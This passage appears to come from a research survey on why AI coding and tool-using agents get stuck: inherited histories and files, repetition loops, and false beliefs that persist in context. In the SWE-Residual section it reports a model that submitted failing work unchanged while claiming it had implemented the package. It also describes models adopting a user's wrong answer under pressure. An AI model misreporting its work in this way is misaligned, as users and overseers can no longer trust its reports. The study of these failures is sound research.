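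The models did worst with the full history and best with the machine alone, but even without the history they did much worse than from a clean start. So the history and the state of the machine both hurt performance. Average success was 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on the recovery tasks. Part of that drop may be a selection effect, since the recovery tasks exclude everything that gpt-4o-mini could solve. The models also ranked differently, with GPT-5 scoring only 20.2% from a clean start but coming first in recovery.

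A year later, *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson et al., 2026) reported a much larger experiment, in which one model started a task from SWE-bench Verified and another took over at a fixed step. The experiment used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families, Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol). The second model always received the edited files, along with the full history, a summary, or only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task. The second model's ordinary runs on the same tasks serve as the full-restart condition.

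| Success rate (%) | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and history kept | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Files kept, history dropped | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Both discarded | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |

These figures separate the effect of the history from the effect of the files, which a restart alone cannot do. When the stronger Claude model took over from the weaker one, a full restart scored 10.0 points higher than continuing. Most of that gain, 6.8 points, came from discarding the weaker model's files, and the other 3.2 came from dropping its history. For the GPT pair the gain was 16.2 points, and most of it, 12.2 points, came from dropping the history.

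When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, dropping the history lowered its score by about five points in both families, and discarding the stronger model's files lowered it more. An inherited history can evidently help or hurt, depending on which model wrote it and which model reads it.

None of these success rates is near zero, because Ganz and colleagues included every task on which the first model was still working at the switch, not only runs that had gone wrong. Their experiment measures the average effect of an inherited history, which might not reveal a few severe dead ends.

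KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found that an agent taking over a task did better with a record of the earlier work. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points across 75 programming tasks, froze the repository, and let a successor continue with or without the record. When the successor was the same Qwen model, it solved 46.4% of the cases from the files alone and 52.5% with the full record, and the median number of actions and tool results fell from 99 to 41. Devstral, a weaker successor, gained 14.9 percentage points with the record.

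The histories were very different from those in *Recovery-Bench*, which may explain the apparent contradiction. KC and Budathoki interrupted runs after the first edit, after the first test result, or after the first edit that followed a failed test, whether or not the run was going well. In 61 of the 181 cases, the repository already passed the tests. Their prompt also described the record as evidence to verify, not as established fact. Even at the points after a failed test, the record raised the Qwen successor's success rate by 12.9 points, twice its overall gain.

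Clearing the context can also fail because it deletes something the agent needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on tau2-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. The results of the tool calls appear only in the agent's own turns. When the experimenters removed those turns, success fell to 0% for every model, and none of their more careful edits did better than the full context. If the agent scores low after a context reset in the four-cell test, one should therefore check what the reset removed before blaming the environment.

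### When the files carry the false picture

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two cells with a cleared context in *SWE-Residual*. Three models attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench and from DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks. The researchers kept 198 final states in which the model had declared the task complete but hidden tests still failed. Five other models then attempted the same tasks twice, once from the clean starting state and once from the inherited final state. They received only the original request, with no hint of an earlier attempt.

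All five models did worse with the inherited work, losing 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. Gemini-3.8-Flash, for instance, fell from 72.2% to 20.0% on DeepSWE. The inherited work was mostly good, since the median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

Li and colleagues call the pattern behind these losses "acceptance bias". The agents used the existing work to decide what remained to be done and did not check that work against the request. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed attempts on DeepSWE, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, but the same agents passed most of those tests when they started clean. Some files needed changes that the earlier model had not made. Agents changed at least one such file in over 40% of their clean runs but in at most 15% of runs that began with inherited work, even though they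 often opened these files.

In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 tests. The model had passed all 11 from a clean start. This time it inspected the changes and ran the package's own tests, which passed. It submitted after 43 steps without changing any files, though its closing message began, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

In the four-cell test, this is a fault in the environment, because restoring the files helps an agent whose context is fresh. It is not an environment dead end, because any of the agents could have discarded the inherited changes with one or two commands and started over, though none did so on DeepSWE. A false picture of the task can thus survive a context reset in the files, and the new session reads it back into its context within a few steps. This may also be why Graviet and Shah's new agents did so much worse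 on the failed run's machine than from scratch.

Recognising the problem helped only partly. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed attempts, far more often than the other models they checked, but it still lost 32.0 points on DeepSWE. The losses might be smaller if the agent were told that the earlier attempt had failed. Li and colleagues deliberately withheld that information, but a harness that resets a stuck agent could easily provide it.

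### Restoring the environment under an old conversation

Few studies have tested the remaining combination, a restored environment with the old context. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to it in *LongDS-Bench*, a benchmark of 68 data-analysis tasks, each a series of about 33 requests that build on one another. The agent writes Python code in a notebook that keeps its variables between requests. The researchers wiped the notebook's variables and intermediate results once, partway through a task, but kept the whole conversation. They then compared accuracy on the later requests with an uninterrupted run. They ran this experiment only with GPT-5.4.

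The reset helped slightly where the uninterrupted run's accuracy on those later requests was below 70%, and did substantial harm where it was higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes corrupted variables when the run has gone badly and useful ones when it has gone well.

That explanation is plausible, but luck would produce a similar pattern even if the reset did nothing. Tasks on which the uninterrupted run was unlucky would land in the low group and tend to do better on any second attempt, while the lucky ones would land in the high group and tend to do worse. Comparing the reset runs with a second uninterrupted run of each task would show how much of the effect comes from the reset.

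If corrupted variables had been the main trouble in the weak runs, wiping them should have produced more than a small gain. The conversation kept its old code and mistaken results, so an agent could rebuild the same errors. Xu and colleagues also left out five tasks on which the uninterrupted run had answered at most one request correctly, which were the most likely places to find an agent that was truly stuck.

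### Gaps and confounds

| Study | Continue | Context reset | Old context, restored files | Full restart | Author of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | yes | only where the files were unchanged | no | yes | the same agent |
| Letta | yes | yes | no | yes | a weaker model |
| Ganz and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | a weaker or stronger model |
| KC and Budathoki | yes | yes | no | no | the same or another model |
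| Li and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes | another model, history withheld |
| Xu and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | the same agent |

None of these studies filled all four cells, and several practical problems affect the cells they did fill.

Agents fail hard tasks in every experimental condition. Shen and colleagues' agent never solved 28 of its tasks, and changing the context on those would reveal little. Restricting the study to tasks of medium difficulty solves this problem, but the results then describe only 14% of the tasks.

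Selecting failed runs creates a different bias. A run that failed once may still have had a fair chance of succeeding, so its failure doesn't give the success rate for the "continue" cell. To estimate that rate, the researcher has to resume the run repeatedly from the same point. In the restart experiment, all 30 runs had failed, but continuing them from the restart point succeeded 26% of the time. Comparing new attempts with the original failures would have counted that 26% as a benefit of restarting.

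The step budget is harder to deal with. An agent that continues from step 80 of 100 may fail because it has only 20 steps left, whatever its context contains. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 31% of all continuations ran out of steps, and the share rose to 62% for runs that had originally hit the limit. To check the effect of the budget, they repeated the first pass on ten runs, allowing the full 100 steps from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position in six of the ten runs, and where it changed, it moved later. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, 58% of continuations ran out of steps, and the decisive step moved later in all ten runs of the same check. For that model, a "point of no return" may often mean only that too few steps were left.

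Giving every cell the same step budget fixes this. The real restarts had only the steps left over from the first attempt, but the restart figures in the comparison by Ganz and colleagues come from complete ordinary runs, which lost no steps to a first attempt. This difference may make the files look somewhat more harmful than they were.

The most awkward confound is which model wrote the history. A context dead end involves an agent's own context, but the experiments that most clearly separate the effects of history and files mostly used a history written by another model. A strong model that inherits a weak model's transcript has to deal with mistakes it might never have made, though it might also reject those mistakes more easily than its own. When KC and Budathoki had the same Qwen model write and read the history, the history helped on average, but they had not specifically selected failed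 runs.

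## Repetition loops

The 183 failed edits to utils.py look like a loop, but counting loops across many runs takes a stricter test. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, provide one. Let $a_t$ be the agent's tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returned, and let $\kappa$ strip out differences in spacing and argument order. Step $t$ is a looping action if

$$(\kappa(a_t),\, o_t) = (\kappa(a_i),\, o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t,$$

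that is, if the same tool with the same arguments has already returned the same observation. A run loops if it contains at least one such step.

In one run, the model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server and got the position (3, 0). It repeated the search twice with the same result, because it had not marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run.

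The observation distinguishes a loop from useful polling or retrying. An agent that checks on a software build every minute sends the same call each time, but it learns something new when the call returns "finished". The criterion still misclassifies some edge cases. If the build is still running, two checks return the same message and the second counts as a loop. Rerunning a test after an edit and getting the same error also counts as a loop, although the agent has learned that the edit did not help.

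The criterion also misses an agent that changes one character of a hopeless edit each time, so the utils.py calls count only where the agent resent an identical edit. Chen and colleagues had reason to leave out near-duplicates, because when Qwen3-8B had its full history, such calls were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed. LoopRoute used a looser test based on the visible state and the action.

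### How repeated text leads to more of it

Repetition is an old problem in language models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits Holtzman and colleagues with drawing wide attention to it in 2020, by showing that low-temperature sampling can produce generic and repetitive text. In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues showed that each further copy of a sentence in the context raises the probability that the model will write it again.

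Part of the explanation lies in the model's attention heads, the components that let it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Some of them are induction heads, which *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes as heads that complete a repeated pattern. If the context contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. This is useful for finishing a long name or following a format. In an agent's context it can work as follows:

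1. The agent writes a call, the call fails, and the harness appends the call and the error to the context.
2. The model begins its next action. If the first few tokens match the start of the failed call, the induction heads favour the token that came next in that call.
3. Each copied token makes the match longer, which makes the following token easier to copy too.
4. The finished copy fails as well, and the harness appends it. The context now holds two examples to copy from.

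The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory in which induction heads come to dominate the model's output, so that the probabilities concentrate on a single continuation. *LoopGuard* (2026) shows attention maps from looping models that fit this theory, with attention concentrated on a short, repeated stretch at the end of the text.

Copying explains why a loop gets stronger, but a loop can begin without it. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model may prefer an easy action that makes no progress because it never learned to identify the useful one. Suppose the training data choose the easy action with probability $p$ and the useful one otherwise, and the model can't distinguish the useful action from $n-1$ others. Its best option is to give each of these $n$ candidates a probability of $(1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the useful action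 gets 0.14 and the easy one 0.30, so at temperature zero the model always picks the easy one.

One test of this used a small model trained to walk through a graph, where the useful action was to take the correct branch out of five and the easy action was to return to the start. At temperature zero, the model often bounced between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. In a second version, the training data also included traces that only looped, as one example in a thousand. This barely changed how the model began a walk, but after it had looped a few times, its probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1.

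Real reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, show a similar build-up. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's uncertainty about the next token falls abruptly towards zero when a loop begins. The model often makes the same point in different words before it starts repeating text word for word. On 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, open reasoning models looped in 15% to 62% of their answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning looped in about 5%.

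The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models of the same family. At low temperature, for example, the rate was 37% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 76% for one with 1.5 billion. Duan and colleagues report no significant relation between looping and size. Their figures show a decline within the same family, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but none within Qwen3. How a model is trained probably matters at least as much as its size. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), it is also unsettled whether the root cause is repetition in the training text or something about the trained network, because the experiments that test causes have used few models.

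### When the error message doesn't help

Unlike a model writing free text, an agent gets an error message after each failed call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether that message makes the agent less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan tested six models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Three of the models also repaired short Python programs.

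Each test item paired a point in a task with a tool call that would fail there, such as one with a missing argument or a misnamed tool. Gumaan measured the probability that the model would write that exact call, both before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the call and its error. The probability rose on average in all six models, although an effective error message would lower it. For each model, it rose on at least 90% of the office items.

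The average increase was 17.4 nats for a whole call, or about one nat per token. Each nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among the four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. At temperature zero, the models never produced the failed call before the failure, but afterwards they reproduced it exactly on 19% of items on average. The smallest model repeated it on 43% of items, and two of the six never did.

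Recording a failure puts the text of the call into the context and also tells the model that the call failed. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. Write $C$ for the context before the attempt, $a$ for the failed call, $o$ for the error and $o_0$ for the neutral reply. The total change in log-probability is

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

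In the office tasks, copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The remaining 2.8 nats came from the error message, which made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In the repair tasks, the error messages made the models less likely to repeat the failed program, but the copying term was far larger.

Several further tests point to the wording of the call as the cause:

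- Shortening the error message, or adding a hint about how to fix the call, made no measurable difference.
- Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python often does, raised the log-probability of a repeat by another 0.7 nats.
- A second identical failure added 3.3 nats, and a third brought the addition to 4.0.
- Recording a different failed call instead removed 13.7 nats, even though the two calls shared most of their text.

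Copying also favoured the correct call, which often differs from the failed one by a single argument. The correct call gained 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call gained much more.

### Which remedies stop the repeats

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks on its own, at temperature zero and with six steps per task. The harness handled failed calls in six different ways:

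| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
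| Describes the failure and blocks the call | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed step and retries | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failure caused by far the most repetition. A failed call usually leaves the environment unchanged, so deleting the call and its error restores the exact context that produced the call. At temperature zero, a model given an identical context writes an identical action. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible in six steps. If an agent first fails at step two and repeats that failure through step six, four of its five failures are repeats.

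This is consistent with the earlier test, where no model wrote the failed call from the clean context, because Gumaan had constructed those calls and they were rarely what the model would have written. When an agent makes its own mistake at temperature zero, the mistake is by definition made up of the model's most probable token at each step in that context.

The result is therefore weak evidence about deletion at higher temperatures, where the model can draw a different action from the same context, as Gumaan points out. For a mistake the model was unlikely to make, a clean context might be the best remedy, since the failed call's share was 0.06 in a clean context instead of 0.54. Clean restarts also raise other questions, such as what useful information they delete.

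With the instruction not to repeat failed calls, the drop in repeats was small enough to be chance, and in the earlier tests the same instruction did not change the probability of a repeat. But the agent solved 58% of the 24 tasks with the instruction and 42% without it, a difference of four tasks. Gumaan does not explain why it solved more.

None of the remedies that clearly reduced repeats raised the success rate. In one task, the agent tried to write a converted distance to a file and sent the same invalid call five times. When the harness blocked that call, the agent stopped repeating it exactly but kept the mistake and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. About 18% of this small model's actions were sentences instead of tool calls, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, and no way of recording failures would fix that.

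### Do larger models behave the same way?

Within each model family, Gumaan found a weaker effect in larger models because they copied less. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the number only to warn against relying on it. The study doesn't show whether a frontier model would become more or less likely to repeat a failed call.

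An experiment by Chen and colleagues with the larger Qwen3-8B appears to show the opposite. They copied its runs at 300 points and deleted the record of the most recent completed call from half of the copies. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and 3.3% with it.

The two results are compatible. Gumaan's calls were mistakes that the models were unlikely to write, so their probability started low and copying could raise it. Chen and colleagues' calls were steps that the agent had actually chosen, and without a record of having made them, it had the same reasons to choose them again. With the record, the agent could see that the step was done. A second experiment looked at 150 points where the agent had looped. The agent chose the repeated call 73.7% of the time before first making it, 4.9% of the time immediately afterwards and 16.5% of the time by the point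 of the loop, so the record's effect weakened as more text accumulated.

The record also helps the agent distinguish a loop from a sensible retry. At 80 points where an earlier attempt had returned a different result, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 51.7% of the time with the record in view. When a harness instead told the agent what the call would return, the rate fell to 20.6%, which would prevent many worthwhile retries.

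A loop can therefore come from too little context as well as too much. When the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped rose from 29.0% to 57.3%, and most of the increase came from calls that remained only in the summary. Clearing the context would not help an agent that repeats a step because it has lost the record of taking it.

Larger models still loop on the same benchmark, CodeGym, in which agents solve programming puzzles by calling tools. With the full history, Qwen3-32B looped in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.3%. These figures don't show that copying causes the loops.

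Written warnings also work poorly in models much larger than those Gumaan tested. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. When Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated itself and the harness added a written reflection on the loop, the agent still repeated the same action 61.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's loop rate was still 58.7% with a reminder. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 did not help with looping either. The agent looped in 63.3% of runs, although it solved slightly more tasks.

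Sampling several actions when an agent loops looks more promising. Lee and Choi drew four candidates from the looping agent and found that all four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in 8.4%. In one example, the agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, while another candidate typed the web address directly. Their harness discards candidates that match the loop and lets the agent choose among the rest. For Qwen3-VL-8B, where this was the only change, success rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with 50 steps per task. This small gain shows that the model could sometimes already produce an action that would end the loop.

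Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to break out of loops. Their method, DeLoop, collects looping actions from an agent's own runs, pairs each with the first later action that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer the later action. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rates rose more for larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B.

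The result for Qwen3-8B suggests that many of its loops wasted steps without affecting whether it succeeded. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered fastest, it succeeded in 30.1% of runs after 2.7 steps on average. The untrained agent succeeded just as often, but took 13.0 steps.

### How often agents loop

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by a network of government AI institutes, including hacking challenges attempted by two unnamed models. The testers counted a run as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments on at least three consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4% of Model F's runs and 28.9% of Model E's. The agent's written reasoning stayed nearly the same from one turn to the next in 3.6% of Model F's runs and 55.3% of Model E's. Raising Model E's limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly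 improved its results, so it was not simply running out of tokens.

This criterion ignores the observation, and the report's own examples show why that matters. In one, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which might be a loop or the way through a maze. In another, the agent said it was giving up and called the tool for doing so, then did the same on the next turn. Its stated reason was that the system no longer responded to tool calls. If that was true, the fault lay outside the agent's context.

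*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulation of the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another, and found that it did better when some of its feedback was false. GPT-4o chose which part to move and then read a description of the result, which sometimes stated the opposite of what had happened. With accurate descriptions, it solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the descriptions were false, it succeeded 2.85 times as often, or in about two thirds of trials. Above 40%, its success rate fell.

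Loops showed the opposite pattern, appearing in about 80% of trials without noise and about 26% less often at the 40% noise level. Zenkri and Brock suggest that accurate feedback can sustain a loop because a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state again. A false report gives it a different context. This explanation fits Gumaan's finding about identical contexts, but the experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and did not manipulate the loops themselves.

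Their measure of loops is also loose, since it counts any trial in which a sequence of three or more moves appears twice. With only four parts to choose from, even an agent moving them at random would, by a rough estimate, meet this condition in about three quarters of trials lasting 20 moves, the limit on the physical robot. Trials that succeed early have fewer moves in which a sequence could recur, so some of the link between fewer loops and more success could come from the measure.

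| Study | What counts as a repeat | Agents | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Same call and same observation as any earlier step | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with full history | 29.0%, 26.0% and 21.3% of runs |
| Seah and colleagues | Same call on three or more consecutive turns | Model F, Model E | 12.4% and 28.9% of runs |
| Lee and Choi | Same action as in the previous step | Three models that run on local hardware | 7.1% to 32.1% of steps |
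| Zenkri and Brock | Any sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice | GPT-4o, accurate reports | about 80% of trials |

These figures are not comparable with one another, and none of them measures how often context dead ends occur. Runs that loop fail more often. With summaries in use, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that looped and 12% of those that did not. But hard tasks produce longer runs, which have more opportunities to loop. In Qwen3-8B's full-history runs, repeated calls that returned something *new* were more strongly associated with failure (odds ratio 2.0) than exact loops were (1.6). Both kinds of repetition are partly a sign that the agent was already struggling.

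### When a loop is a trap

An agent that repeats itself may well stop on its own. Suppose that after each repeat it repeats again with a fixed probability $r$. The chance of at least $k$ further repeats is $r^k$, and the average number of further repeats is $r/(1-r)$.

| Chance of repeating, $r$ | Three further repeats | Ten further repeats | Fifty further repeats | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
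| 0.54 | 16% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 61% | 99 |

Gumaan's figure of 0.54 is alarming as a response to an error message, but if the chance of repeating the call stayed at that level, the agent would usually escape after a repeat or two. At 0.99, an agent with 50 steps left would more likely than not use them all on the same call. In a run like the one on utils.py, the chance of another failed edit must have been even higher. For 182 more failures after the first to be as likely as not, it would have to be about 0.996.

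In practice $r$ is unlikely to stay constant. Gumaan's second failure raised the log-probability of the failed call by 3.3 nats, and the third brought the total increase to 4.0 nats. If the alternatives had stayed as they were, the chance of a repeat would have risen from 0.54 to about 0.97 and then 0.985, and the chance of ten further repeats would be about 46% instead of 0.2%. The 46% is probably too high, because the alternatives share text with the failed call and would rise too. Still, the calculation shows how a mild tendency to repeat can become hard to escape within a few steps.

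The number of repeats so far is also evidence about $r$. If half of all loops have $r = 0.54$ and the other half have $r = 0.99$, a loop that continues for three further repeats is about six times as likely to have the higher value as the lower one. After ten, it is more than 400 times as likely. OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same observation four times. Under these assumptions, about 86% of the loops it flags would have $r = 0.99$.

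A high $r$ shows only that the agent's continuation value is low. For the loop to be a context dead end, the same agent must also have a reasonable chance of success from a fresh context. An agent at temperature zero that makes the same first mistake in every new session does not meet that condition. Neither does the small model that kept returning to the start of its graph because it had never learned which branch to take. Both count as too weak for the task, even if their transcripts resemble those of an agent trapped by its own history.

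## False beliefs that the context keeps alive

An agent can try something new at every step and still make no progress if all its attempts rest on the same false statement in its context. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent that maintains a web shop reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no because its context still holds the old threshold.

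That belief is out of date but not entrenched, because the agent has seen nothing that contradicts it. An entrenched belief is a false statement in the context that the agent keeps acting on after seeing evidence against it. If the agent rereads the file and corrects itself, a single observation was enough to correct the belief. If it finds the number 50 in the file and still answers no, the belief is entrenched. An agent that never opened the file is ignorant, since it has no wrong number to act on.

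"Belief" here only describes how a piece of text affects what the model does. Write $f$ for the false statement, $o$ for the evidence against it, $m$ for the rest of the context and $A$ for the actions that make sense only if $f$ is true. The pull that $f$ still exerts is

$$\pi(A \mid m, f, o) - \pi(A \mid m, o).$$

The second term is needed because a model may make the same mistake without having read $f$, in which case deleting $f$ would not help. A small pull can be reasonable, since an agent can't always tell which of two conflicting texts is wrong.

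*Martingale Score* (2025) defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update towards existing leanings whatever the evidence. For a reasoner that weighs evidence correctly, present confidence $b_t$ is the best forecast of later confidence, so $E[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t$. A model violates this if its confidence predictably moves further in the direction it already leans. The test needs many cases, so it can't show whether a single run is stuck.

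### How a guess comes back as evidence

False statements in the context can come from users, outdated files, or the model itself. When the model writes down a wrong guess, it reads that guess at the next step alongside the user's instructions and the tool results. The wrong diagnosis in the Matplotlib run entered the context this way.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to such guesses when more information arrives. The researchers cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. If the user mentions the melting last, the model can reasonably answer "3 hours" before that message, but must then change its answer to 5 hours, because only 12 snowballs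 an hour survive.

Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the model got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it got the complete instruction at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because when the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their performance with the complete instruction.

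The models could often still do the tasks. Their good runs, measured at the 90th percentile, were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Lowering the temperature to zero did not close this gap. Laban and colleagues trace the bad runs partly to models that propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on that solution too heavily. Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model can later mistake for the user's requirements.

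In one experiment, they repeated everything the user had said in a final message and let the model try once more. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per message | One piece per message, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

With everything repeated, the last message the model received contained all the information it would have had in a fresh conversation. The model still scored 14 to 18 points lower than in a fresh conversation, so the earlier conversation hurt its performance. The true drop may be larger, because a conversation counted as solved if any attempt was right, and longer conversations allowed more attempts. But the earlier conversation contained the user's scattered messages as well as the model's own guesses, so the comparison does not isolate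 the effect of the guesses.

Two other results fit the idea that the guesses matter. The two models that Laban and colleagues tested on translation did as well when they received the document a few sentences at a time, and in that task a new message never requires the model to revise its earlier work. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer in the early turns, and the model's accuracy in piecemeal conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, although the training also directly targeted the final answer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) favours a different explanation, a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets the request.

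The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-message performance. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* described a rerun by Laban's team on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

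*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) extended the test to factual questions that require several linked facts, using ten models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Without access to documents, the models' performance fell by 17%. When a system searched for documents at every turn, using everything the user had said so far, performance fell by 11.7% and the spread between runs grew by 47%. Some of that drop occurred because the reworded questions retrieved worse documents, not because of false beliefs. The smaller percentages aren't evidence that the newer models are better, since short factual answers leave less to revise than a program does.

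Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation is failing to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. This should leave the model's guesses behind, unless the model copies them into the consolidated text, which is a risk with any summary.

### When the user withdraws a false claim

*Reset Is Not Recovery* measures how much of a false claim's pull remains after a user has withdrawn it. The experiment uses seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro contains harder questions from many subjects. For each question, a program picks one of the wrong answers at random before any model sees it. The test then runs as follows:

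1. The model answers the question in a clean context, which gives the probability it assigns to the chosen wrong answer $w$ without any pressure.
2. The user argues for $w$ in three messages, starting with "I think the answer might be" and ending with "The correct answer is definitely". The model answers again each time.
3. The user or the harness tries to undo the damage, for example by telling the model to ignore the earlier claim.
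4. The model answers once more, and the experimenter compares the probability of $w$ with its clean value.

The remaining pull is

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w),$$

which is almost the quantity defined above, with a wrong answer in place of a wrong action. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro, the probability of $w$ was 0.09 in a clean context and 0.93 after the third message. An instruction to disregard the claim brought it down only to 0.73, so $\Delta$ was 0.63.

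Each combination of a model and a question set counts as one pair, which makes 14 pairs. The remedies differed sharply in how many they restored to clean behaviour:

| Remedy | Earlier conversation | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the claim | kept | 2 of 14 |
| User says the claim was wrong | kept | 2 of 14 |
| Warning in the system instructions | kept | 2 of 14 |
| Model told to verify its answer | kept | 3 of 14 |
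| Neutral summary | replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Restated question, user claims excluded | replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion | removed | 14 of 14 |

The counts for the verbal remedies make them look worse than they are. To count as restored, a pair had to come close to its clean value on five measures at once, and it could fail by overshooting. After the instruction to ignore the claim, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong TruthfulQA answers 0.058 *less* probability than in a clean context, which exceeded the permitted margin of 0.025. Four of the seven models ended within 0.06 of their clean value on TruthfulQA. The evidence of entrenchment is stronger on MMLU-Pro, where all seven models kept a pull of at least 0.18 toward the wrong answer. Averaged over all 14 pairs, $\Delta$ was 0.30, and the models still chose the user's wrong answer 41.2% of the time.

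Deleting only part of the argument was not enough either. For five pairs with a strong pull, removing the most insistent message reduced the average $\Delta$ from 0.46 to 0.41. Removing the two most insistent messages reduced it to 0.28, even though the user's remaining message only suggested the answer. The average reached zero only after all three messages were removed.

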